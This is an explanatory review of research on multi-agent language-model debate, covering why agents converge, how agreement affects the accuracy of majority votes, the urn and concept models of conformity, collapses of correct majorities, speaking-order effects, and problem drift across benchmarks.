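Batra and colleagues followed the debate procedure of Choi and colleagues but allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. With the original limit of 512, between 28% and 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses broke off before the final answer. This makes it more plausible that cut-off answers contributed to the earlier study's large losses in accuracy on mathematics, though the Qwen2.5 model used in that study may have written shorter solutions.

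To find out when agents change their minds, the researchers stopped them right after they had read the others' responses, before they had written any reasoning, and forced a choice. Among Qwen agents that changed their answer, 65.4% in debate already picked the answer they would eventually give, compared with 22.3% in self-revision. The difference was smaller for Llama (52.4% and 35.4%) and large for Gemma (48.5% and 12.6%). So other agents' messages often change an answer before the agent starts reasoning, whereas a second look changes it mostly during the reasoning.

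For Qwen, the researchers then replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text. A neutral sentence repeated to the same length barely changed the difference between debate and self-revision, but reasoning about another question cut that difference from 43 points to 4.6. Unrelated reasoning can therefore displace what an agent has just taken from its peers, which is another reason not to treat it as a test of length alone.

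Stronger models may be less likely to change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent chose the same option at its last turn as at the start. In a separate probe, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed its own earlier statement less strongly after another agent's argument than after neutral filler of the same length, so the argument's content had an effect beyond its length. Inkling's endorsement rarely changed. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so these results don't show whether the models would also resist a good correction.

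The best evidence about many rounds comes from a subset of 600 questions that Batra and colleagues ran for twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at round 0, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with only about 36% after the same number of rounds of self-revision. Repeated second looks produce some agreement among copies of a model, but most of the agreement in a long debate comes from the agents reading one another.

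## How can agreement make the group's vote less accurate?

When copies of one model read each other's responses for many rounds, nearly all of them end up giving the same answer. Whether this makes the group's vote less accurate depends on which answer they settle on. A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent because agents that make different mistakes can outvote one another's errors. The vote loses this advantage if every agent copies one randomly chosen agent, but keeps it if every agent adopts the majority answer.

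### What independence is worth

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The vote is right when at least three agents are, which happens with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

If five agents answer independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.8$, a majority of them will be right 94.2% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the accuracy of the group's vote falls by 14 points to 80%.

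| Individual accuracy (%) | Vote, independent agents (%) | Vote, all copying one agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 94.2 | 80 |
| 60 | 68.3 | 60 |
| 40 | 31.7 | 40 |

In the last row, independence makes the group's vote less accurate, because voting amplifies whichever answer the agents lean towards, and here they lean towards the wrong one.

With more than two possible answers, an answer can win with less than half the votes. If agents are right 40% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong options, a vote among five independent agents picks the right answer 54.9% of the time, with ties broken at random. So agents that are usually wrong still benefit from voting if their mistakes differ, but not if they all make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do.

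Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions. Agents that are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest average 80% individually, but their vote reaches only 84.1%. Copying each other can therefore lose them only about four points, compared with 14 if they were 80% accurate on every question. On professional medicine, where debate did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, plain voting had beaten a single agent by less than one point.

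### A model of debate with beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues describe debate with a mathematical model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. In each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer in the previous round. A Bayesian reasoner would update this way if each answer were a new piece of evidence.

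Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. After they read all five answers, their counts depend on how many were right.

| Right answers among five | Chance (%) | New counts | New belief in the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | (3, 7) | 30 |
| 1 | 7.7 | (4, 6) | 40 |
| 2 | 23.0 | (5, 5) | 50 |
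| 3 | 34.6 | (6, 4) | 60 |
| 4 | 25.9 | (7, 3) | 70 |
| 5 | 7.8 | (8, 2) | 80 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%. The same holds for any starting counts. If an agent's counts add up to $A$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p.$$

Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value, so debate makes an agent neither better nor worse on average. They note the link to Pólya's urn, a classic problem in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

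Early draws matter most in such an urn. In round 1, the agent adds five new answers to starting counts that total five, which can raise a belief from 60% to 80%. By round 5, it adds five answers to a total of 25, which can raise a belief from 60% to only 66.7%. The model therefore predicts that most of the change comes early, as it did in most of the measured curves.

#### What the model implies for the vote

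Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate. Zhu and colleagues go further and describe the result as a proof that debate can't beat a majority vote in expectation. But the theorem is about each agent's belief, and the accuracy of the group's vote can change while that belief stays constant.

In the example, the five agents share one of the six beliefs in the table after round 1 and then answer independently. Averaged over the six cases, their vote is right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before the exchange, and it falls to 66.2% after round 2. The agents were all influenced by the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

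If the agents instead start with counts of 2 and 3, leaning towards the wrong answer, the same calculation shows the vote's accuracy rising from 31.7% to 33.3%. This implies that debate weakens the amplifying effect of a vote, which lowers accuracy on questions where agents lean towards the right answer and raises it where they lean towards the wrong one. The model therefore doesn't rule out that debate beats voting.

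#### What the model leaves out

The theorem requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each reads only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, where only one gives the right answer at round 0. After the exchange, the agent opposite that one has a 20% belief in the right answer, while both its neighbours have 40%, so its belief should rise in the next round.

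The model also gives every answer the same weight, whatever the reasoning behind it. If an agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, reading three right answers and two wrong ones leaves its belief in the right answer at 60%. Counting right answers double would raise it to 69%, while counting wrong answers double would lower it to 50%. Zhu and colleagues show that expected belief in the right answer rises when agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. Giving more weight to confident mistakes would lower it.

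Finally, in the theoretical model, an agent's belief does not change when it thinks again, although self-revision changed many answers in the experiments with GPT-4o. *Learning from Self-Debate* adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read. Expected belief in the right answer then rises or falls depending on whether the critique favours that answer.

#### How well it fits

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction directly by running the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point. They did this for three rounds of formal logic questions with each of their two main models, using sparse communication. In all six comparisons, average individual accuracy in the reruns was within 2.3 points of the previous round. These results are good support for the prediction, but they come from only one benchmark.

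The model fits Qwen's arithmetic results badly because individual accuracy dropped sharply after the first exchange. By round 3 the group's vote was right only 67.0% of the time, less often than a single agent working alone (81.4%). Lost independence alone can't explain this, because if the agents had copied one another at random until they all agreed, the vote's accuracy would have dropped from 99.0% to only about 81%. The rest of the loss must come from agents getting worse at the task. At round 5 the vote was still 17.6 points more accurate than the average agent, the same lead as before the debate.

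Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern on CommonsenseQA. Individual accuracy rose from 67.7% for an agent working alone to 73.1% at round 2, while joint accuracy fell from 78.0% under plain voting to 72.7%. Joint accuracy fell because voting, which added ten points without debate, added none at round 2. With 300 questions, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors, but by round 5 it had grown to eight points, or just over two standard errors.

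### Why following the majority does not change the vote

Agents that give up correct answers to agree with the majority can't fully explain debate's losses in accuracy, though papers on debate often blame them. If every agent that changes its answer switches to the one currently in the lead, that answer only gains votes, so the result stays the same. A correct agent that gives in to a wrong majority makes a harmful flip, but plain voting would have got that question wrong anyway.

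For five independent agents that start out 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, the possibilities compare as follows.

| What the agents do | Individual accuracy (%) | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their own answers | 80 | 94.2 |
| All copy one agent at random | 80 | 80 |
| All adopt the majority answer | 94.2 | 94.2 |

The argument assumes that agents can see the overall majority, but agents that read only a few others may follow a local one. For example, nine agents might be arranged in a ring, each following the majority among itself and its two neighbours. If their answers are B, B, A, B, B, A, A, A, A, then A leads by five to four. Only the agent between the two pairs of Bs switches, so B wins by five to four.

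The argument also fails when agents speak in turn from the start. If later speakers copy the first one, no independent majority forms. GPT-4.1 came close to such copying when it spoke after Claude in the moral-dilemma debates.

#### Agreement without a change in accuracy

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether programs were correct. Among the 291 programs with complete records, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange. Accuracy changed by less than one point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved to the majority view that the model had been shown.

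This was an easy test of whether debate harms the vote, because only 10 of the 291 programs began with a four-to-three split. The study started with 600 programs but dropped any for which software couldn't read a judge's reply, which removed a disproportionate share of the contested ones. Much of the agreement also didn't depend on peers, since asking the judges to look again without showing them any other verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity.

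#### A theory of majority dominance

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of why majorities are hard to resist. They assume that a model answers by inferring an underlying idea, or "concept", from everything in its prompt. The weight of a concept $\theta$ for a question $x$ and peer responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

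Each response multiplies the weight a model gives to a concept, so a few similar responses can outweigh the question. Suppose the question favours the right concept over a wrong one by ten to one, and each mistaken response is twice as likely under the wrong concept. After three such responses the right concept still leads by ten to eight, but after four it trails by ten to sixteen. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, they eventually outweigh both the question and the other responses. They also prove that in very large groups of identical agents, the leading concept stops changing from round to round.

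In one test, older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, each read eleven responses. Researchers varied how many of the responses supported a chosen answer, and the more that supported it, the more likely the model was to repeat it.

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, agents follow the others roughly in proportion to how many give each answer, so a minority keeps some influence and can occasionally win. In the multiplying model, by contrast, a large majority takes over completely. The group then gives the same answer that plain voting would have given, so debate wastes computing but doesn't introduce new errors.

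Majority dominance is still harmful if it stops a group from correcting a shared mistake. Estornell and Liu prove that, under their assumptions, average accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses simplified debates in which each agent is in one of two states. It shows that when the models' answers have little randomness, individual bias and conformity together can lock a group into a biased answer, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely.

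In Estornell and Liu's experiments, six copies of one model debated for ten rounds and beat the average single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, from 53% to 88%. Agents would produce such gains by adopting the majority answer, even without any useful discussion. The results don't include plain voting, so we can't tell whether debate added anything more.

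#### Making agents hold to the majority

Choi and colleagues tested two changes that tie agents more closely to the majority. In the "Conformist" version, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps that answer. In the "Follower" version, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise revises as usual.

| Qwen2.5-7B, joint accuracy at round 5 (%) | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
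|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 67.0 | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| Conformist | 89.0 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| Follower | 90.0 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Plain voting | 99.0 | 94.0 | 76.9 |

Both versions recovered most of the accuracy that debate had lost, though neither matched plain voting. The gains came almost entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. If following the majority had caused the losses, more of it should have made them worse.

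Under the Conformist rule, a correct majority of three or more agents can't break up, yet accuracy on arithmetic was ten points below plain voting. Choi and colleagues also tried an idealised version in which any agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. That should protect correct majorities even better, but it scored only 94.0% on arithmetic, compared with 99.0% for plain voting. Either the right answer had often won the original vote with just two of the five agents, or the debates and the plain vote started from different answers, which would make the plain vote a slightly unfair baseline.

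### How groups lose a correct majority

A debate can do worse than plain voting only if some groups start with the right answer in the lead and end with a wrong one. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted these cases, which they call collapses, and the opposite cases, which they call corrections. In their debates, three copies of one model answered MMLU-Pro questions and then revised their answers for three rounds.

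With GLM-4.6, accuracy on 200 questions barely moved, from 76.0% to 75.5%. Debate broke six of the 152 correct majorities and corrected five of the 48 wrong ones. Across 6,925 debates with several models, 253 correct majorities collapsed in this way. Of these collapses, 149 began in round 1, 47 in round 2 and 57 in round 3, so later rounds can still break a correct majority, though most collapses began in the first.

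Corrections were much more common than collapses in these debates. In the 6,525 debates that used open models, keeping the original vote would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. Debate was therefore about 8.5 percentage points more accurate than plain voting, a far better result for debate than Choi and colleagues found.

Some of this advantage probably comes from ties. When three agents gave three different answers, the researchers picked the alphabetically first one, which made plain voting look less accurate than it would with a sensible tie-breaking rule. A follow-up experiment counted such groups as undecided. With gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, set to low effort, debate added 81 correct answers on 2,000 questions. Of these, only 35 came from corrections outnumbering collapses, and the other 46 came from groups moving into or out of ties.

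Other models lost correct majorities far more often. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another reasoning model, lost 87 of 472 correct majorities and corrected only 42 of 344 wrong ones. Its accuracy was 47.2% both before and after the debate because ties resolved in favor of the correct answer made up the difference.

How often agents change their answers is a poor predictor of how often the group loses a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

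#### Narrow majorities and unstable answers

Initial disagreement predicted collapse well. In a subset of 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority, Li, Liu and Yuen compared those that collapsed with those that did not. When one debate was picked at random from each group, the collapsed one had started with more disagreement about 88% of the time (counting ties as half).

Chance alone would produce this pattern, even if no agent persuaded another. Suppose that in each round every right agent has a 10% chance of becoming wrong and every wrong agent has a 20% chance of becoming right, independently of the others. On a yes-or-no question, a group that starts a round with all five agents right has a 0.9% chance of losing its correct majority in that round. The chance is 4.3% if four agents start out right and 18.2% if three do.

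The group is even more likely to overturn a narrow wrong majority, with a probability of 41.4%. But if the agents are good at the task, correct majorities are much more common than wrong ones, so the group has more opportunities to lose a correct majority.

Ministral-3-8B lost many correct majorities on GSM-Hard as its answers scattered, though the short answer limit may have caused this. By contrast, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that on logic puzzles, agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Conformity probably helped there, since the pressure to agree favoured the right answer.

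Peers cause some of the losses. In the follow-up by Li, Liu and Yuen, agents that revised alone from the same starting answers turned fewer correct majorities into wrong answers than agents that debated, but they left more ties. When ties counted as wrong, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. When each tie instead got the average credit a random choice would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it.

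#### Persuasive minorities

A minority can also win if its messages are persuasive enough. Batra and colleagues measured this persuasiveness by showing an agent different parts of a message from a peer that disagreed with it. They recorded the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing the peer's final answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and seeing its reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. If agents respond to reasoning as well as to the number of votes, one convincing but wrong argument can draw them away from a correct majority.

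The description of the peer also mattered. Telling an agent that the peer had a strong rather than a poor track record on such questions multiplied the odds by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had much less effect. Showing agents such information during a debate could help if it is accurate, but a wrong label would give a mistaken agent extra influence.

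Agents also favour their own earlier answers. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, the agent's odds of choosing that text's answer rose by a factor of two to almost four, depending on the model. This preference should protect a correct majority, because each member has its own earlier answer and the support of the others.

### Three agents with one effective vote

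Batra and colleagues also measured how much independence survives a long debate. For each question they recorded which of the three agents were right, and from this they estimated the correlation $\rho$ between agents. They then calculated an effective number of independent voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of three equally correlated votes has the same variance as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3 if the agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together.

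On questions where the agents disagreed at round 0, the three models had between 1.51 and 1.87 effective voters at the first turn of the debate. After twelve rounds they had between 1.02 and 1.07, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 or more. A vote among the three agents was then worth hardly more than one agent's answer. After twelve rounds of self-revision instead of debate, the models had between 1.70 and 2.10 effective voters.

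This doesn't mean the group had become less accurate. A group that has adopted its majority answer also has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 1, but each agent is now as accurate as the original vote. When the researchers included every question with a reference answer, the effective number of voters was down to 1.07 for all three models after three rounds, yet debate was slightly more accurate than plain voting. These averages include some losses. Llama's joint accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge and reasoning.

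The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer clearly increased. After three rounds, it was 9.8% with debate and 6.6% with self-revision for Qwen, and 19.2% and 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma, debate added 3.6 points. Most of these groups had been wrong from the start. When Qwen or Llama began with a wrong majority, debate made that answer unanimous 76% of the time, while self-revision did so 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

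Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, the share was about the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. Batra and colleagues conclude that overturning the initial majority is not what makes a debate go wrong. This holds for most wrong answers, but when a plain vote would have been right, the group can end up wrong only if the debate overturns its majority. These cases determine whether debate is less accurate than a vote.

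Even when accuracy holds steady, agreement removes the close votes that show which verdicts need checking. In Shu's code-judging experiment, the initial vote on all 600 programs was right 65.3% of the time when the judges split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise. By round 3, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its test cases. This corrected the group's verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate, but never changed the verdict after any round of debate.

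## Do models lose track of the question in a long debate?

The length of a debate could also lower accuracy. If every message stays in the prompt, an agent may miss the parts that matter as the text grows. Agents may also drift from the task and argue about something the question didn't ask. Some evidence supports both explanations, but it doesn't establish either as a main cause of the measured losses.

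### How long is a debate transcript?

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that their GPT-3.5 agents mostly attended to the newest responses in long debates. They expected that models able to take longer inputs would cope better, or that summaries of the early rounds would help. In their tests with many agents, giving each agent a summary of the others' responses worked better than giving it the full text. But a summary can also drop mistakes or make the most popular answer stand out, so the gain may not come from the shorter text.

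If $N$ agents each write $L$ tokens per round and the prompt keeps every response, an agent at round $t$ reads about $NtL$ tokens. With five agents and 300 tokens per response, that is 1,500 tokens at round 1 and 7,500 at round 5. If agents see only the previous round, the transcript they read stays at 1,500 tokens.

Current models can take in far more than this, but they don't use all of it equally well. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As inputs grew, the models stayed fairly reliable at recall, which means finding a fact stated in the text, but got steadily worse at state tracking. In one state-tracking task, a model has to follow balls under cups through a long series of swaps, and a single missed swap can spoil the answer. At 512,000 tokens, even the strongest commercial models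 often did no better on such tasks than simple guessing strategies, although the researchers had told them not to rely on code.

An agent in a debate probably needs both recall, to return to the question, and something closer to state tracking, to identify each agent's current answer after several have changed theirs. A long transcript is therefore more likely to make an agent lose track of the current answers than of the question. But even the shortest inputs in this benchmark are slightly longer than the five-round transcript above.

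*General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models on inputs closer in length to real debates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a limited set of options, all made the least use of evidence in the middle of inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On questions about long documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000, but the longer documents came with different questions, which may have been harder.

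In a full transcript, the question usually comes first and the newest responses come last, with the early rounds in between. If agents neglect the middle, they should overlook old arguments before they overlook the question. This fits what Du and colleagues noticed in 2023.

Performance depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on basic tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions.

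### What conversations with users suggest

Models also do worse when they receive a task in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models got the complete instructions at once. When the models got all the parts in one message, their scores were 95.1% of those with the original instructions.

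Conversation length doesn't explain this loss well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the instruction came in two parts, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. If length had been the problem, reliability should have kept falling as turns were added.

Repeating the task helped only partly. When the user restated every part at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. But the model scored 90.9% when it got the same list of parts with no conversation before it, so the earlier exchange still lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, proposed full solutions too early and then relied on them too much.

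This is only partly relevant to debates, where agents get the complete question at the start and don't have to guess missing details. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, which would matter much less in a debate. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance in such conversations, so the loss isn't a fixed limit of these models.

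A more recent experiment separates the effect of a conversation's content from that of its length. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by an average of 0.069. When the word was repeated until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the average rise was almost the same, 0.068.

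So the content of the earlier replies caused the harm, and their length added nothing measurable. A repeated word is probably easier to ignore than real prose, though, so other kinds of long text could still distract a model. The effect was also small, with an average gain of 0.027 across all 2,973 conversations. The result suggests that a debate transcript can do harm by keeping an agent's own earlier mistakes in view. That would fit Batra and colleagues' finding that debating agents prefer their own earlier answers.

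### Does it matter who speaks last?

If agents favour the newest text, the order in which they read responses should affect their answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, using ten agents and one exchange. They followed the procedure of Du and colleagues but varied the order of the responses. In one version, they used the answer key to put the agents with correct answers last.

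The table shows accuracy in percent on two reasoning tasks, working out an order from clues and identifying geometric shapes.

| Model | Logic, independent vote | Logic, usual order | Logic, correct agents last | Shapes, independent vote | Shapes, usual order | Shapes, correct agents last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
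| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 81.6 |

Moving the correct agents to the end raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 22.8 points on both tasks. The stronger models gained much less, partly because they had less room to improve. The advantage persisted in debates of up to six rounds.

The last speakers also had more influence when they were wrong. In another test, an agent read 40 responses supporting one answer, then a growing number supporting another. About 20 later responses were enough to change the outcome half the time. An agent that only counted votes would have kept the first answer. The test used only three questions and two small Qwen models.

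This preference for late speakers lowers accuracy only if wrong answers tend to come last, and in an ordinary debate they don't. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between fixed and random speaking orders, though the fixed order produced more agreement. Speaking order can therefore change the outcome of individual debates and make results noisier without causing a general decline in accuracy.

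Real debates have no answer key, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the agent with the most common answer last. This usually raised accuracy by less than four points. Qwen2.5-3B gained more on the logic task, going from 41.2% to 50.0%, but that was below the 54.0% from an independent vote.

### Debates with a short memory

Debates that limit how much earlier discussion agents receive are a better test of whether growing transcripts cause the losses. Kaesberg and colleagues gave agents the task again every round, along with at most two earlier turns, yet accuracy still fell slightly as the debates got longer.

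In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) restricted what agents saw even further, to the previous turn and the solution that had won the last vote, and repeated the task in every prompt. In the version published in March 2026, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B agents on MMLU-Pro still fell from 60.3% after the first turn to 55.7% after the seventh. The two studies share several authors and the same software, so they aren't fully independent. But Choi and colleagues also showed agents only the previous round and found that accuracy fell.

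In all these debates, the input stops growing after the first few turns, so a growing transcript can't explain why accuracy keeps falling after that. Length could still matter in the first exchange, when several long responses are added to the question. The tests with unrelated text suggested such an effect for Ministral, but not for Qwen.

A short memory may also cause problems. If the group rejects an argument in turn 3, but an agent no longer has access to that turn in turn 6, the group may go over the argument again.

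Kaesberg and colleagues let agents challenge the final answer. Agents did so about 10% less often when they could read the discussion, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. Background material from Wikipedia made no noticeable difference. The discussion seems to have made the answer more convincing, and its content seems to have mattered more than the amount of text, although the two kinds of text may have differed in length.

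### Problem drift

Agents sometimes lose track of the question even when it's in the text they are given. In one debate that Becker and colleagues published, the agents have to fill in a missing word in a sentence. The sentence says that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because one of them was easier to reach, and the missing word is which one.

The group first votes for the dresser, which is correct. But one agent has argued that the fan was *harder* to reach, which is true but changes the wording of the sentence. In the next turn, the other two agents accept the argument, and the group's answer becomes the fan.

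Becker and colleagues define "problem drift" as a gradual loss of performance as agents diverge from the original task. They studied it on ten tasks, mainly with three Llama-3.1-70B agents that had different expert roles, such as statistician or translator. The agents debated for seven turns and voted on a solution after each one. They spoke one after another from the start, so even the first vote came after an exchange.

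To measure drift, the researchers scored the group's solution after every turn. If $M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y)$ is the quality of the solution at turn $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in that turn is

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y).$$

When these changes are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{r=2}^{7} \text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(7)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(1)}, y).$$

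A debate counts as drifting over the seven turns if its last solution scores lower than its first. This measures whether quality fell, but not why. A group that copied one member's wrong answer would count as drifting even if it discussed only the question.

#### How often debates got worse

The table compares the solutions after the first and seventh turns. The last column covers debates whose solution got worse at any point, and shows how many later regained their earlier quality.

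| Task | Got worse (%) | Improved (%) | Recovered after a loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT19) | 69.9 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 69.5 | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| Summarising news (XSum) | 54.1 | 37.9 | 19.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 11.8 | 6.1 | 44.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 25.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.7 | 8.1 | 23.3 |
| Missing words (WinoGrande) | 8.6 | 6.8 | 39.4 |
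| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 8.2 | 5.7 | 45.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 4.7 | 3.8 | 39.1 |

More debates got worse than improved on every task. If $w$ debates got worse and $i$ improved, the difference is about $(w - i)/\sqrt{w + i}$ standard errors from zero. On MMLU-Pro, 97 got worse and 45 improved, which gives 4.4 standard errors. The figure is 5.2 for following instructions and about two for StrategyQA and moral judgments. For the science questions, missing words and algebra, the difference could easily be due to chance. (These figures are slightly too high where the same question appeared in more than one of the study's three random samples.)

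This is stronger evidence of harm from later rounds than Choi and colleagues found. On MMLU-Pro, average accuracy also fell at every step, by 2.3 points at the first and by 0.3 to 1.0 points at each later one. Most of the later drops are too small to be reliable on their own, but the curve is closer to a steady decline than most others that have been published.

The low recovery rates are harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups often can't recover once they have drifted. But a group that loses the right answer in turn 7 has no turns left to recover it, and agents that agree with each other seldom change any answer, right or wrong.

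Becker and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on 355 MMLU-Pro questions. Every answer that was right after the first turn was wrong after the seventh, while nearly three quarters of the initially wrong answers became right. A fault in the scoring or answer format seems a more likely cause than the debate itself, so the study provides little reliable evidence about models newer than Llama-3.1.

#### Is rewording a sentence drift?

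The highest rates of drift occur in translation, paraphrasing and summarising, where the score measures how closely a text resembles one reference text. Almost any change in wording changes this score a little, and a debate counts as worse even if its score drops only slightly.

In one published example, the agents translate a German sentence about a statement that would be arrogant. They spend their turns discussing whether to replace "statement" with "claim" or "assertion", and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". This may waste time, but they are still working on the translation.

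The changes don't seem to be neutral, since five times as many translations moved away from the reference as towards it. A model's first draft may be its most ordinary translation, and therefore the closest to what a human translator wrote. Later versions could then score lower without being worse translations. To show that they are worse, the study would need human ratings or at least the average size of the loss. "Overediting" would be a better name than "drift" for what happens in these debates. The decline on MMLU-Pro is more serious, because a lower score there means that a correct answer became wrong.

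#### Did the agents leave the task?

Becker and colleagues tried to measure distance from the task directly. They used a small language model to turn the messages and the task description into vectors that represent their meaning, and tracked how similar they were. Changes in this similarity barely correlated with changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro (0.024). The method is crude, because agents can stay close to a question's vocabulary while misreading it, but the result doesn't support the idea that groups fail by changing the subject.

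The researchers also had eight language technology experts read excerpts from 170 debates that had got worse. Each excerpt contained the turn where the debate got worse and the turn before it, and the experts could choose more than one label.

| Problem | Excerpts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress, such as repetition | 60 | 35 |
| Low-quality feedback | 45 | 26 |
| Lack of clarity, such as overanalysis | 43 | 25 |
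| Going off-topic or not following instructions | 35 | 21 |
| Missing or invented knowledge | 28 | 16 |
| Logical error | 28 | 16 |
| Poor engagement with the others | 25 | 15 |
| Language error | 23 | 14 |
| None of these | 29 | 17 |

Only about a fifth of the excerpts have the label closest to losing track of the question. In most of the others, the agents seem to have stayed on the task but handled it badly. For example, one group had correctly answered that 19% of 13- to 15-year-olds in China had been in a physical fight at school within a year. One agent then cited a survey that supposedly said 29%, and the others accepted that figure because the source sounded credible.

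The labels can't show what caused the losses. Becker and colleagues point out that repetition, the most common problem, doesn't change an answer by itself. The readers also saw only debates that had got worse, so agents may repeat themselves just as often in debates that stay correct. Only one person labelled each excerpt, so nobody can check whether different readers would have agreed.

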